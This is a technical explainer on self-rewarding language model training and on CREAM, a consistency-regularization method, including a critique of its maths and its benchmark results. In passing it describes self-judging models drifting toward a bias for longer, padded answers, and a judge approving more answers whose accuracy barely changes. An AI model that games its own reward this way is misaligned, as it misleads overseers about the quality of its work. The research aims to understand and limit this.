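# Consistency regularization for language models that judge their own training data

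## How a model is trained on its own judgments, and how its judging can drift

Developers train a large language model in stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers. Preference training usually comes next, and teaches the model from comparisons that mark one answer to a prompt as better than another. Human annotators used to make most of these comparisons, which is slow and expensive. Since 2024, researchers have experimented with letting the model make them instead. In this self-rewarding loop, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, trains on the resulting comparisons, and starts again with its updated weights.

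Each time a model trains on its own judgments, the way it scores answers changes along with the way it writes them, so an error in one set of scores can carry over into the next. Regularization is any addition to training that stops a model from fitting its data too closely, and consistency regularization is a family of methods for limiting the carryover of scoring errors. These methods compare the current model's judgments with those of a second judge, often a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights from an earlier round), and give less influence to judgments on which the two differ.

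### One round of the loop

Later methods mostly modify the loop that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out. One round runs as follows.

1. A separate model with fixed weights supplies new prompts.
2. The current model writes four different answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so it scores each answer three times and the average counts.
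4. The highest-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". Together they form a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs, and the result both writes and judges in the next round.

Using only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gives the model a clear contrast to learn from. But when scores are noisy, the highest-scoring answer is more likely than the others to have been overrated, and the lowest-scoring answer is more likely to have been underrated.

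The training in step 5 is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. Give each answer y a reward r(y). The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 then depends only on the difference:

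P(1 beats 2) = σ(r(1) − r(2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The older approach fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons with this formula, and then trained the language model to earn high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can write down the best solution to that second problem. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, where β sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. Solving for the reward gives

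r(y) = β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model. The last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Write s(y) for the part in square brackets, which is the implicit reward. The DPO loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(β [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

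Under the Bradley-Terry model, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns to the label being right. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the other way. The formula treats every label as certain, whether it came from a careful annotator or a model guessing at random.

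### Two judges inside one model

A model can judge in two ways. As a prompted judge, it reads written instructions and replies with a score or a choice. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues used gives an answer one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, usefully answering the basics, being well organized and helpful, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. Suppose four answers average 4.33, 3.67, 3.33 and 2.67 over three scorings. The first and last form the pair. The middle two might have scored 4, 4, 3 and 4, 3, 3, a difference of one point in one scoring, so a second run could easily swap them. The prompt's wording also matters a great deal. Using the same model, Yuan and colleagues found that this prompt matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs, while another five-point prompt that presented the scale as multiple choice matched only 26.6%.

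The other way to judge needs no instruction. It ranks answers by their implicit reward s(y), which measures how much training has raised each answer's log-probability. Suppose the current model gives answer A a log-probability of −42 and the reference model gives it −50, while answer B gets −30 and −33. The implicit rewards are 8 and 3, so A ranks higher, although B is far more likely under both models. Training has multiplied A's probability by about 3,000 and B's by about 20. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the gap of 5 becomes 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, which can be read as the model giving A a 62% chance of being the better answer. An ordinary preference label sets that probability to 100%.

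The implicit reward needs a reference model other than the one doing the judging, since a model compared with itself scores every answer zero. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), who call their method SCIR, point out in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the implicit reward usually reproduces the labels of pairs the model has already trained on. The prompted judge uses a more general skill and can more easily contradict those labels, but it requires a more capable model. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) chose the implicit reward in *CREAM* because they judged models of about 7 billion parameters too weak to score answers reliably from a prompt.

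### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues ran their loop on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written examples from the Open Assistant collection and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the evaluations that agreed with the human ranking. The judge therefore started from a human standard, but the researchers added no human labels after that. They trained on 3,964 preference pairs in round 1 and 6,942 in round 2.

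Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.94% after SFT, 15.38% after round 1 and 20.44% after round 2. A third round raised it to 22.97%, half the previous gain, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. The average answer also grew, from 1,092 characters after SFT to 1,552 after round 1 and 2,552 after round 2. They noted that this may account for some of the gain, since evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher.

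*Self-Rewarding Language Models* tests the judge on held-out Open Assistant prompts, each with several ranked answers, by counting how often the model puts a pair of answers in the same order as the human ranking. A model fine-tuned without the judging examples agreed with the human ranking on 65.1% of pairs. Adding those examples raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement came from the judging examples, which had been filtered using human rankings. The self-rewarding loop added 3 points, on a test set of 541 examples. The test also used human-written answers, whereas in the loop the judge scores its own model's answers, and nobody measured its accuracy on those.

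No step in this loop specifically trains the model to judge. Yuan and colleagues suspected that its judging improved as a by-product of better instruction following. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes the lack of such training as a major limitation, and adds a step in which the model grades its own judgments and is trained on those grades. This raised the judge's agreement with GPT-4 and with people, but according to a survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), the gains slowed in later rounds, probably because the model's answers had moved away from the human-written ones.

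Papers number their rounds differently. Yuan and colleagues call the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model M1, and their "Iteration 2" is the first model trained on self-generated preferences. Others start from M0 or count iterations from zero. From here on, round 1 means the first preference training after SFT. The fourth line below is the method from *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains with DPO twice in each round.

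| Work | After SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, the original loop | M1 | M2 | M3 |
| Wang and colleagues, CREAM | M1 | M2 | M3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, SCIR | M0 | M1 | M2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Temporal Self-Rewarding | M0 | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 |

### How a wrong label reaches the next judge

Suppose the judge ranks a long, padded answer above a short, correct one. If the label came from the implicit reward, it necessarily matches the model's existing preference, and DPO then widens the reward gap that produced the label. The model's preference for the padded answer may rise from 62% to 80%. The added confidence comes only from the label, but it will count as evidence if implicit rewards are used to judge the next round. A prompted judge is affected less directly. DPO changes the weights that write the answers, and because the same weights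 also score them, the scoring changes too, in a direction that is hard to predict.

Training also changes the answers being judged. If a model has learned to pad, the next four answers it generates will all be padded, so the sample will no longer include a concise answer that might have exposed the error in its judging.

A single bad label among several thousand probably does little, and errors in random directions partly cancel, but errors in the same direction across many pairs add up. In the CREAM paper, Wang and colleagues trace such errors to forced choices. When two answers are about equally good, the judge must still pick a winner, so any slight bias it has decides the label. They hypothesize that small models stop improving because this bias builds up over rounds. Results from Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this. When they ran the plain loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval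 win rate rose over three rounds from 16.14% to 28.44%, while average answer length grew from 1,549 to 2,871. The length-corrected win rate peaked at 26.74% after round 1 and then fell to 24.01%. A judge's bias toward longer answers could explain this pattern, but these figures measure the answers rather than the judge's verdicts, so they don't show the bias directly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports other self-play experiments in which a judge approved more and more answers while their accuracy barely changed.

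### Drift or improvement

It would be convenient if every changed verdict were a sign of trouble. But a judge that is getting better must also contradict its predecessor, and Zhou and colleagues make this point about their own measure: an improved judge can give labels that are both better than the old ones and inconsistent with them. "Judge drift" therefore means only a change that takes verdicts away from the intended standard. (*PromptOps* (2026) uses the same phrase for something else, a fixed judge that loses agreement with people because the cases it sees have changed.)

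Suppose an old judge and a new judge each compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is truly better. The old judge gets 70 pairs right, the new judge gets 75 right, and both are right on 60. They disagree on 25 pairs. The new judge has drifted on 10 of those and corrected a mistake on the other 15. On the remaining 15 pairs, both judges are wrong and agree. A method that discounts all disagreements would give less weight to 15 corrections in order to give less weight to 10 new errors, and it would leave the 15 shared errors at full weight. If the new judge were worse than the old one, the method would discount more new errors than corrections. The two judges' verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether the new judge is better or worse.

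A judge can improve on some comparisons while getting worse on others. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a loop that trains a judge alongside the model that answers, and reports the judge's accuracy after every round on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. Holding the judge to its first checkpoint would have prevented the loss on easy pairs, but also the larger gain on hard ones. However, measuring these changes requires a benchmark with known answers, which a self-rewarding loop lacks during training.

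### Where the idea of consistency comes from

Training a network to match its own earlier predictions goes back to image recognition, where labelled pictures were scarce and unlabelled ones plentiful. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, kept a running average of the network's predictions for each image, Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z, where z is the newest prediction, and penalized the squared distance between the current prediction and a target computed from that average. Averaged predictions tend to be more accurate than the latest one alone. On photographs of house numbers with only 500 labels, the error rate was 5.12%, compared with 31.59% for training on the labels alone. Accuracy also stayed above 90% even when 80% of the labels were random. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights instead of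 its predictions. The averaged copy, called the teacher, provides the targets for the copy being trained and changes only slightly with each update.

Tarvainen and Valpola write that if the self-made targets weigh too much, the network suffers from "confirmation bias" and stops taking in new information. Laine and Aila had to phase in their penalty slowly to keep the network from settling into a useless solution. Both methods limited these failures by including real labels in the same loss, but the preference rounds of a self-rewarding loop have none. The labels in the noise experiment were also wrong at random, which does less harm than errors that follow a judge's bias. The image results are therefore encouraging about the technique, but they don't carry over directly to self-rewarding loops.

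### Three places to intervene

In a self-rewarding loop, consistency regularization can influence how much weight a label gets, which pairs are selected, or where the reward or the examples come from.

Adjusting the weight usually means label smoothing, which is training towards a probability such as 0.8 in place of a certain 1. Let g stand for β [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] and t for the target. The smoothed loss is

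loss = −t log σ(g) − (1 − t) log σ(−g)

This is the ordinary DPO loss on the pair with weight t, plus the loss on the reversed pair with weight 1 − t. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) discusses it as conservative DPO. The slope of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − t, which is zero when the model's own probability equals the target. For t = 0.8, that happens at g = 1.39, so training raises a probability of 62% and lowers one of 90%. A hard label has no such stopping point, even if its loss is multiplied by 0.8, because the optimum is still certainty. CREAM is a smoothing method of this kind, with a target that depends on how well the current model and the previous checkpoint agree.

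Smoothing does not always help. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a test with deliberately flipped labels, scored by win rate against PaLM 2-L's answers. With 10% of labels flipped, plain DPO had a win rate of 83.04% and conservative DPO, the smoothed version, had 73.40%. With 30% flipped, the rates were 79.56% and 70.62%. Conservative DPO lost slightly less as the noise grew, but it was still about nine points behind at 30%. The labels were flipped at random, so the test does not show how smoothing handles a judge's systematic errors.

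Selection is blunter because it either keeps a pair or discards it. SCIR trains with DPO only on pairs that the prompted judge and the implicit reward rank the same way. It also adds a penalty that pushes the two judges towards agreement, so it changes the judges as well as the data. Discarding pairs removes doubtful labels but leaves a smaller training set, and probably an easier one, because judges tend to disagree on close calls.

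The last option is anchoring, which ties part of the loop to something that changes slowly or not at all. This can be the reward, which then comes from a fixed or slow-moving copy of the model, or the examples. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, Wang and colleagues anchor the examples by taking rejected answers from the original SFT model whenever those score lower than the current model's worst. They do this because, as the model improves, its best and worst answers become so alike that DPO provides little training signal, which is a separate problem from drift. The current model still does all the scoring, so its judging can still drift.

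## How CREAM weights labels by agreement with the previous checkpoint

CREAM, short for consistency regularized self-rewarding language model, appeared at ICLR in 2025. It keeps most of the self-rewarding loop but softens the labels by using a probability C as the target. C depends on how often the current model and the previous checkpoint rank answers the same way.

When two answers are about equally good, several independent reward models will often disagree about which is better, and Wang and colleagues treat such disagreement as a sign that the label is unreliable. A self-rewarding loop doesn't have several reward models, so CREAM compares the current model with the previous round's checkpoint instead. Wang and colleagues expect the model's preference on a near-tie to vary around 50% from round to round because of random noise in training, and its preference on a clear case to settle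 near 0% or 100%. If so, two successive checkpoints should disagree mostly on near-ties.

### One round of CREAM

M0 is the model before supervised fine-tuning and M1 the model after it. Each preference round then runs as follows.

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. It scores each answer by its implicit reward, with M0 as the reference model, and ranks the five.
3. The previous checkpoint ranks the same five answers by its own implicit reward, also measured against M0.
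4. For each prompt, the algorithm computes Kendall's tau (τ), a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1 to 1.
5. It rescales each tau to (τ + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, and averages over all prompts. The average is the consistency rate C.
6. The current model's top answer becomes "chosen" and its bottom answer "rejected". The previous checkpoint has no say in this.
7. The model trains on each pair in both directions, with different weights:

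loss = C × DPO loss(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) × DPO loss(rejected, chosen)

Step 3 is different in round 1 because the previous checkpoint is M0 itself. M0 cannot serve as its own reference model, so it ranks the answers by plain log-probability. Wang and colleagues' released code does the same by switching off the reference model for this ranking only.

This means the first comparison uses two different kinds of score. M1's score for an answer is log π₁ − log π₀, while M0's is log π₀, so log π₀ enters the two scores with opposite signs. Suppose M0 gives answers A and B log-probabilities of −40 and −60, and M1 gives them −36 and −50. M1's implicit rewards are 4 and 10, which puts B first, while M0's scores put A first. The checkpoints count as disagreeing, although both give A the higher probability. Length could easily produce this pattern, because every extra word lowers an answer's total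 log-probability and also gives fine-tuning another word whose probability it can raise. A low C in round 1 may therefore come from the mismatch in scoring and have little to do with doubtful labels.

### A worked example

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of answers and counts how many the two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

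Five answers make 10 pairs. Suppose the current model ranks them A, B, C, D, E and the previous checkpoint ranks them A, C, B, E, D. The rankings disagree on the order of B and C and of D and E, and agree on the other eight pairs. So τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and (τ + 1)/2 = 0.8. Without ties, the rescaled value is the share of pairs in the same order. Identical rankings give 1, a complete reversal gives 0, and unrelated rankings average 0.5.

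Training uses only one of those 10 pairs, with A as the chosen answer and E as the rejected one. Both checkpoints rank A above E, but the label's weight is still below 1 because they disagree on two pairs that training never uses. The top and bottom of a ranking are the least likely to change places, so C will usually understate how much the checkpoints agree on the pairs used for training. Tau also ignores the size of score differences, so a swap between two almost equal scores counts as much as a swap between scores far apart.

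If every prompt came out like this one, C would be 0.8. The loss would then be lowest, as with any label smoothed to 0.8, where the reward gap g (β times the difference in implicit rewards) equals ln 4, or about 1.39. CREAM's experiments set β to 0.1, so the two implicit rewards differ by 13.9 at that point. The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are then about a million times higher than under the reference model. If the whole gap came from a chosen answer of 200 words, each word would have become only about 7% more likely on average.

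### The gradient, and why a smaller weight is different

Ordinary DPO pushes each pair's reward gap g upwards with a force of 1 − σ(g), while CREAM uses a force of C − σ(g). The table compares both forces for C = 0.8, along with the force from an ordinary DPO loss multiplied by 0.8.

| Model's current probability that the chosen answer is better | Ordinary DPO | DPO loss multiplied by 0.8 | CREAM |
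|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.15 |

Multiplying the loss by a factor below 1 scales the force down. CREAM instead subtracts a constant, 1 − C, from the force, so the force can turn negative. *Provably Robust DPO* proves this relation for conservative DPO, which is the same loss with a fixed target. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes conservative DPO as optimizing to a fixed gap from the reference model. In CREAM, the gap changes each round because C does.

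Wang and colleagues compare multiplying the loss to lowering the learning rate, but multiplying the loss may have even less effect. They trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 0.8 changes the updates very little. In their ablation, CREAM scored higher than DPO with its loss multiplied by 0.25 or 0.5.

Smoothing has a drawback even when the flip rate is known exactly. *Provably Robust DPO* shows that the smoothed loss is a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. Suppose one kind of answer is always better, and random errors flip 20% of the labels. Over many similar pairs, ordinary DPO already settles near 80%, since the wrong labels pull against the right ones. Smoothing each label to 0.8 brings this down to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and so discounts the same errors twice. The paper's alternative subtracts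 the reversed-pair loss instead of adding it. With flip rate ε,

loss = [(1 − ε) × DPO loss(chosen, rejected) − ε × DPO loss(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

which equals the clean loss on average. In a test on writing positive film reviews, with 40% of labels flipped, the average reward after 1,000 training steps was 0.99 for this loss, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for the smoothed version.

A self-rewarding loop probably could not use the correction, which requires random errors at a known rate below one half, because neither the rate nor the pattern of the loop's mistakes is known. The correction also updates the model more strongly than ordinary DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, which would be dangerous if the errors were all biased in the same direction. Smoothing is at least more cautious. A separate objection, from Google DeepMind slides, is that training on soft labels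 in this way teaches a model to predict preferences well but does not always improve the text it writes.

### From a pull towards 50:50 to a softer label

CREAM's loss looks like a heuristic, but one can derive it by adding a regularizer to DPO. Let p = σ(g) be the model's probability that the chosen answer is better. The regularizer is

R = −log p − log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.39. It rises to 1.83 at p = 0.8 and 4.62 at p = 0.99, so it penalizes confidence in either direction. Adding it to the DPO loss with strength λ gives

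−log p + λR = −(1 + λ) log p − λ log(1 − p)

The two coefficients add up to 1 + 2λ. Dividing by that sum does not move the minimum, and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

weight on the labelled order = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ)
weight on the reversed order = λ/(1 + 2λ)

This is label smoothing with the target (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.8 when λ = 1/3. Pulling the model towards indifference is therefore equivalent to softening the label, and softening the label is easier to program because it needs only the ordinary DPO loss and a copy of the data with the pairs reversed. *DPO-PRO* shows a related result, that a version of DPO built to withstand uncertain preferences is equivalent to DPO plus a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. Wang and colleagues describe CREAM's regularizer as acting on answers of similar quality, but nothing in R measures quality, so the regularizer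 acts on every pair, however strong the preference signal.

The equivalence itself is older. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) shows that label smoothing amounts to adding a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The result depends on the direction of measurement. From the uniform distribution to the model's prediction, the divergence gives label smoothing. In the opposite direction it gives a different regularizer, the confidence penalty, as *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) also explains. CREAM's Lemma 3.2 states the label-smoothing direction, but its proof ends with the other one. The two would train differently: at λ = 1/3, label smoothing settles at 80% and the confidence penalty at about 85%. The slip does no damage, because the derivation above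 works directly with R and never uses the lemma. (The lemma also leaves out a constant, which has no effect on training.)

### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

The exact weight (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) is 1 when λ is zero and falls towards one half as λ grows. It never goes below one half because a pull towards 50:50, however strong, can remove the model's preference for the chosen answer but cannot reverse it.

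CREAM approximates the exact weight as 1 − λ, which is close when λ is small. It sets λ to the share of pairs on which the two checkpoints disagree, so the weight equals the consistency rate C.

| λ | Exact weight, (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ) | CREAM's weight, 1 − λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

When C is below one half, the algorithm gives the reversed pair the larger weight, which the regularizer could never do, and the loss trains the model to prefer the answer it ranked last. At C = 0.39, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of −0.45, so training reduces the gap from the first update for every pair that the model orders as labelled.

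This may have happened in practice. Wang and colleagues break down CREAM's training samples and report an average C of 0.39 for the round that turns M1 into M2. They call this acceptable and argue that the method will not rely heavily on reversed preferences, because C could reach zero only if two successive checkpoints ranked every set of answers in opposite orders. But reversed preferences get more weight than the original ones whenever C is below one half. Another table in the same paper gives 0.73 for CREAM at this step and 0.39 for the ordinary self-rewarding loop, so it isn't clear which value the training used. This 0.73 probably matches the exact weight at λ = 0.61 by coincidence, since the table also lists the corresponding tau, 0.46. In the next round C is 0.92, and the approximation is harmless there.

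The paper also defines λ inconsistently. Equation 3.8 defines it as the rate at which the two checkpoints agree, but Lemma 3.4, which relates λ to Kendall's tau, holds only if λ is the rate at which they disagree. If the checkpoints agree on 80% of pairs, λ is 0.8 under the equation and 0.2 under the lemma. Using the equation's definition would soften labels most when the checkpoints agreed most. The algorithm follows the lemma, so the error seems to be in the write-up, not the method.

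A larger gap is that the derivation holds for any λ, so it doesn't justify setting the regularization strength equal to the disagreement rate. Treating C as the probability that a label is correct would justify it without the regularizer, but only if the previous checkpoint were always right, in which case training should use that checkpoint's labels instead.

### What the convergence theorem covers

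Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem, which applies to the loop before the regularizer enters. They split each round into two steps. With the model fixed, the labelling step picks the labels that make the DPO loss smallest, and these are always the model's own current preferences. With the labels fixed, the learning step adjusts the model to reduce the loss further. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so its value must converge. (The proof says the loss is bounded above by zero, where the argument needs a lower bound. This is easy to repair.)

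The theorem concerns the value of the loss, which doesn't depend on which answer is really better. If a model prefers the padded answer with 62% probability, the loss on that pair is 0.48. If training raises the preference to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22, and at 99% it would be 0.01. These losses would be the same if the model had preferred the concise answer. A model that ranks every pair backwards with complete certainty has the same DPO loss as one that ranks every pair correctly. Under the theorem, training could even converge to the overconfidence that CREAM is meant to prevent.

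The proof also has a problem that no small repair fixes. The loss is an average over answers that the current model generates. Those answers stay the same within one round, so the argument holds there. After the round, the new model writes different answers, and in CREAM's experiments it also receives new prompts, so the next round starts with a loss averaged over different pairs. For example, the loss could fall to 0.22 on the old answers and start at 0.40 on the new ones. The proof treats the loss as decreasing continuously across rounds, as if they all shared a single loss function, which would require the distribution of answers to stay fixed throughout training.

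### One number for the whole dataset

C is an average over all prompts, so every training pair in a round gets the same value. Suppose the two checkpoints rank the answers to one prompt identically, for a score of 1, but agree on only 60% of answer pairs for another, for a score of 0.6. Both training pairs then get the average, 0.8, as their target. The first prompt's label gets less weight than its own score would suggest, and the second's gets more.

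In the published CREAM algorithm, the force on a pair is C − σ(g). Among pairs the model orders as labelled, this force is strongest where the model is closest to undecided, as in ordinary DPO. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' description of CREAM as concentrating on pairs with high consistency and learning less from near-ties.

Wang and colleagues average consistency across prompts because they regard it as a measure of the model's uncertainty, not a property of each example, and they argue that the average is a much less noisy estimate. A simple calculation supports the claim about noise. If two rankings of five answers were unrelated, the rescaled tau for a single prompt would still have a standard deviation of about 0.20. The reported standard deviation for the ordinary loop between M1 and M2 is 0.21, so the differences between its prompts may be largely chance. Averaging over some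 9,600 prompts reduces the error to about 0.002. The released code can use a consistency rate for the whole set or one for each sample, and the average scored higher in their tests.

Even the per-sample version would be calculated from all 10 pairs from a prompt instead of the one pair used in training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which is set outside self-rewarding training, estimates the probability that each example's label is wrong. If the probability is below 0.5, training follows the label. At exactly 0.5, the pair has no influence. Above 0.5, the gradient reverses if the model is unsure and shrinks towards zero if the model is confident that the label is right. This method can reverse one suspicious pair without changing the others, whereas a C below 0.5 reverses every pair in the dataset.

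CREAM therefore works more like a shared cap on confidence than a filter for bad labels. The cap is a probability of 80% when C is 0.8 and 92% when C is 0.92, and it rises as successive checkpoints become more alike. This may happen because the judge now applies a sound standard consistently, or because the last round of training hardly changed it, as with a very low learning rate.

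## What CREAM achieved over five rounds of training

Wang and colleagues tested CREAM mainly on versions of Llama-3 and Llama-2 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Both are open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-annotated examples from the Open Assistant collection. For the preference rounds, they combined the Open Assistant prompts with the training questions from five benchmarks into a set of 21,000 prompts without answers. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice science tests, SIQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems.

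The CREAM paper measures the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly after each round. The training prompts and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the results mainly show how much the training loop improves a model on familiar kinds of questions with definite answers.

The main baseline is a plain self-rewarding loop. Like CREAM, it takes its labels from the implicit reward, but it treats them as certain. A second baseline replaces the model's own judging with InternLM2, a separately trained reward model, and uses the benchmarks' correct answers to make the rewards more accurate. Wang and colleagues intended this second baseline as an upper bound on what the plain loop could achieve with a reliable judge.

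### Llama-3 over five rounds

The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent. The external-reward version ran for only two rounds.

| Method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| External reward | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 | – | – | – |

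Plain self-rewarding peaked after one round and finished 11.65 points below the fine-tuned model it started from. CREAM peaked after round 3, at 3.41 points above that model, and lost about a point over the next two rounds. The gap between the two methods grew from 0.73 points after round 1 to 14.14 after round 5, so most of CREAM's advantage comes from avoiding the collapse in plain self-rewarding. That collapse was worst in mathematics, where plain self-rewarding's GSM8K score fell from 78.01% after round 1 to 59.29% after round 5, while CREAM's rose from 81.04% to 82.49%.

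Chance could explain the smaller gaps, such as a lead of 0.73 points, but not a lead of 14. OpenBookQA's test set has only 500 questions and GSM8K's has 1,319, and by a rough calculation the standard error of the five-benchmark average is about half a point. Differences between training runs would add to that, and the accuracy tables have no error bars.

Surprisingly, CREAM finished round 2 ahead of the version with the external reward. Nearly all of that lead comes from GSM8K, where the external-reward model dropped from 80.82% to 76.04% in its second round. On the other four benchmarks the two were almost level, at 83.8% for CREAM and 83.6% for the external reward. The external-reward run presumably had the best labels in the study, so bad judging probably didn't cause the drop. Repeated DPO training with hard labels may damage a model's mathematics even when the labels are good. If so,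 judge drift doesn't fully explain the plain loop's collapse, and soft labels may help simply because they give DPO a stopping point.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the models' answers directly. After round 2, it judged CREAM's answer better than plain self-rewarding's in 34% of comparisons, worse in 21%, and tied in the rest. That 13-point margin was close to the 12 points after round 1, although the gap in benchmark accuracy had more than tripled. Against the external-reward model, CREAM won 11% of comparisons after round 2 and lost 25%, even though its benchmark average was higher.

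### Weaker and larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models for two rounds each. The table shows average accuracy after round 2, with the Llama-3 results from above for comparison.

| Starting model | After SFT | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM | External reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, instruction-tuned | 80.24 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 82.12 |
| Llama-2, about 7B | 49.35 | 40.08 | 50.51 | 59.35 |
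| Llama-2, 13B | 55.41 | 49.33 | 57.46 | not reported |
| Llama-3 8B, not instruction-tuned | 34.52 | 35.55 | 42.67 | not reported |

Two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered the smaller Llama-2's score by more than 9 points. CREAM prevented that loss but raised the fine-tuned model's score by only 1.16 points, compared with 10 for the external reward. The model evidently could have learned much more from these prompts, but not by relying on its own judgments. Softening a poor label limits its harm but doesn't add the information a good label would have contained.

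The results were similar for the 13B model, which Wang and colleagues trained without retuning the settings. Plain self-rewarding lowered its GSM8K score from 36.09% to 20.77%, while CREAM kept it at 36.62% and raised its OpenBookQA score from 67.40% to 73.20%.

The largest gain over SFT, 8.15 points, came from the Llama-3 model without instruction tuning. After SFT, this model scored 31.23% on ARC-Easy, where guessing would get about 25%, and 26.51% on SIQA, where guessing would get about 33%. It also solved 51.25% of GSM8K problems, so its low multiple-choice scores probably reflect trouble with the answer format more than missing knowledge. Some of CREAM's gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format. Wang and colleagues note that most of the improvement came in round 2, and suggest that the implicit reward becomes more useful once the model has had some preference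 training.

None of these models is large, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In the original experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B kept improving from round to round without a regularizer, though on a different test. The CREAM results therefore don't show that a larger model needs a regularizer or would benefit from one.

### Which parts of the method help

CREAM trains the model less strongly, puts some weight on the reversed pair, and sets that weight by comparing two checkpoints. Wang and colleagues tested many variants on Llama-3, which help separate the effects of these changes. The table lists most of the variants by average accuracy after round 2.

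| Variant | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels except where the two rankings are identical | 81.73 | 83.38 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Soft labels only where a prompt's consistency is 0.5 or less | 81.48 | 82.27 |
| A separate C for each prompt | 81.16 | 82.24 |
| C from Spearman's rank correlation | 80.63 | 82.14 |
| Plain loop with a "KL" penalty | 81.03 | 81.81 |
| C from agreement on both the best and worst answer | 80.97 | 81.41 |
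| Plain loop, average score of three judges | 81.49 | 81.34 |
| Plain loop, DPO loss multiplied by 0.25 | 81.29 | 81.32 |
| C set by hand | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| Plain loop, lowest score of three judges | 80.66 | 80.98 |
| Plain loop | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| CREAM with a prompted judge | 80.18 | 80.59 |
| Plain loop with a prompted judge | 77.62 | 77.17 |

The last two rows support using the implicit reward for models of this size. With a prompted judge, the plain loop fell below the fine-tuned model's 80.24% in the first round and stayed below it. CREAM's weighting recovered about 3 points, which only brought the model back to roughly its starting score.

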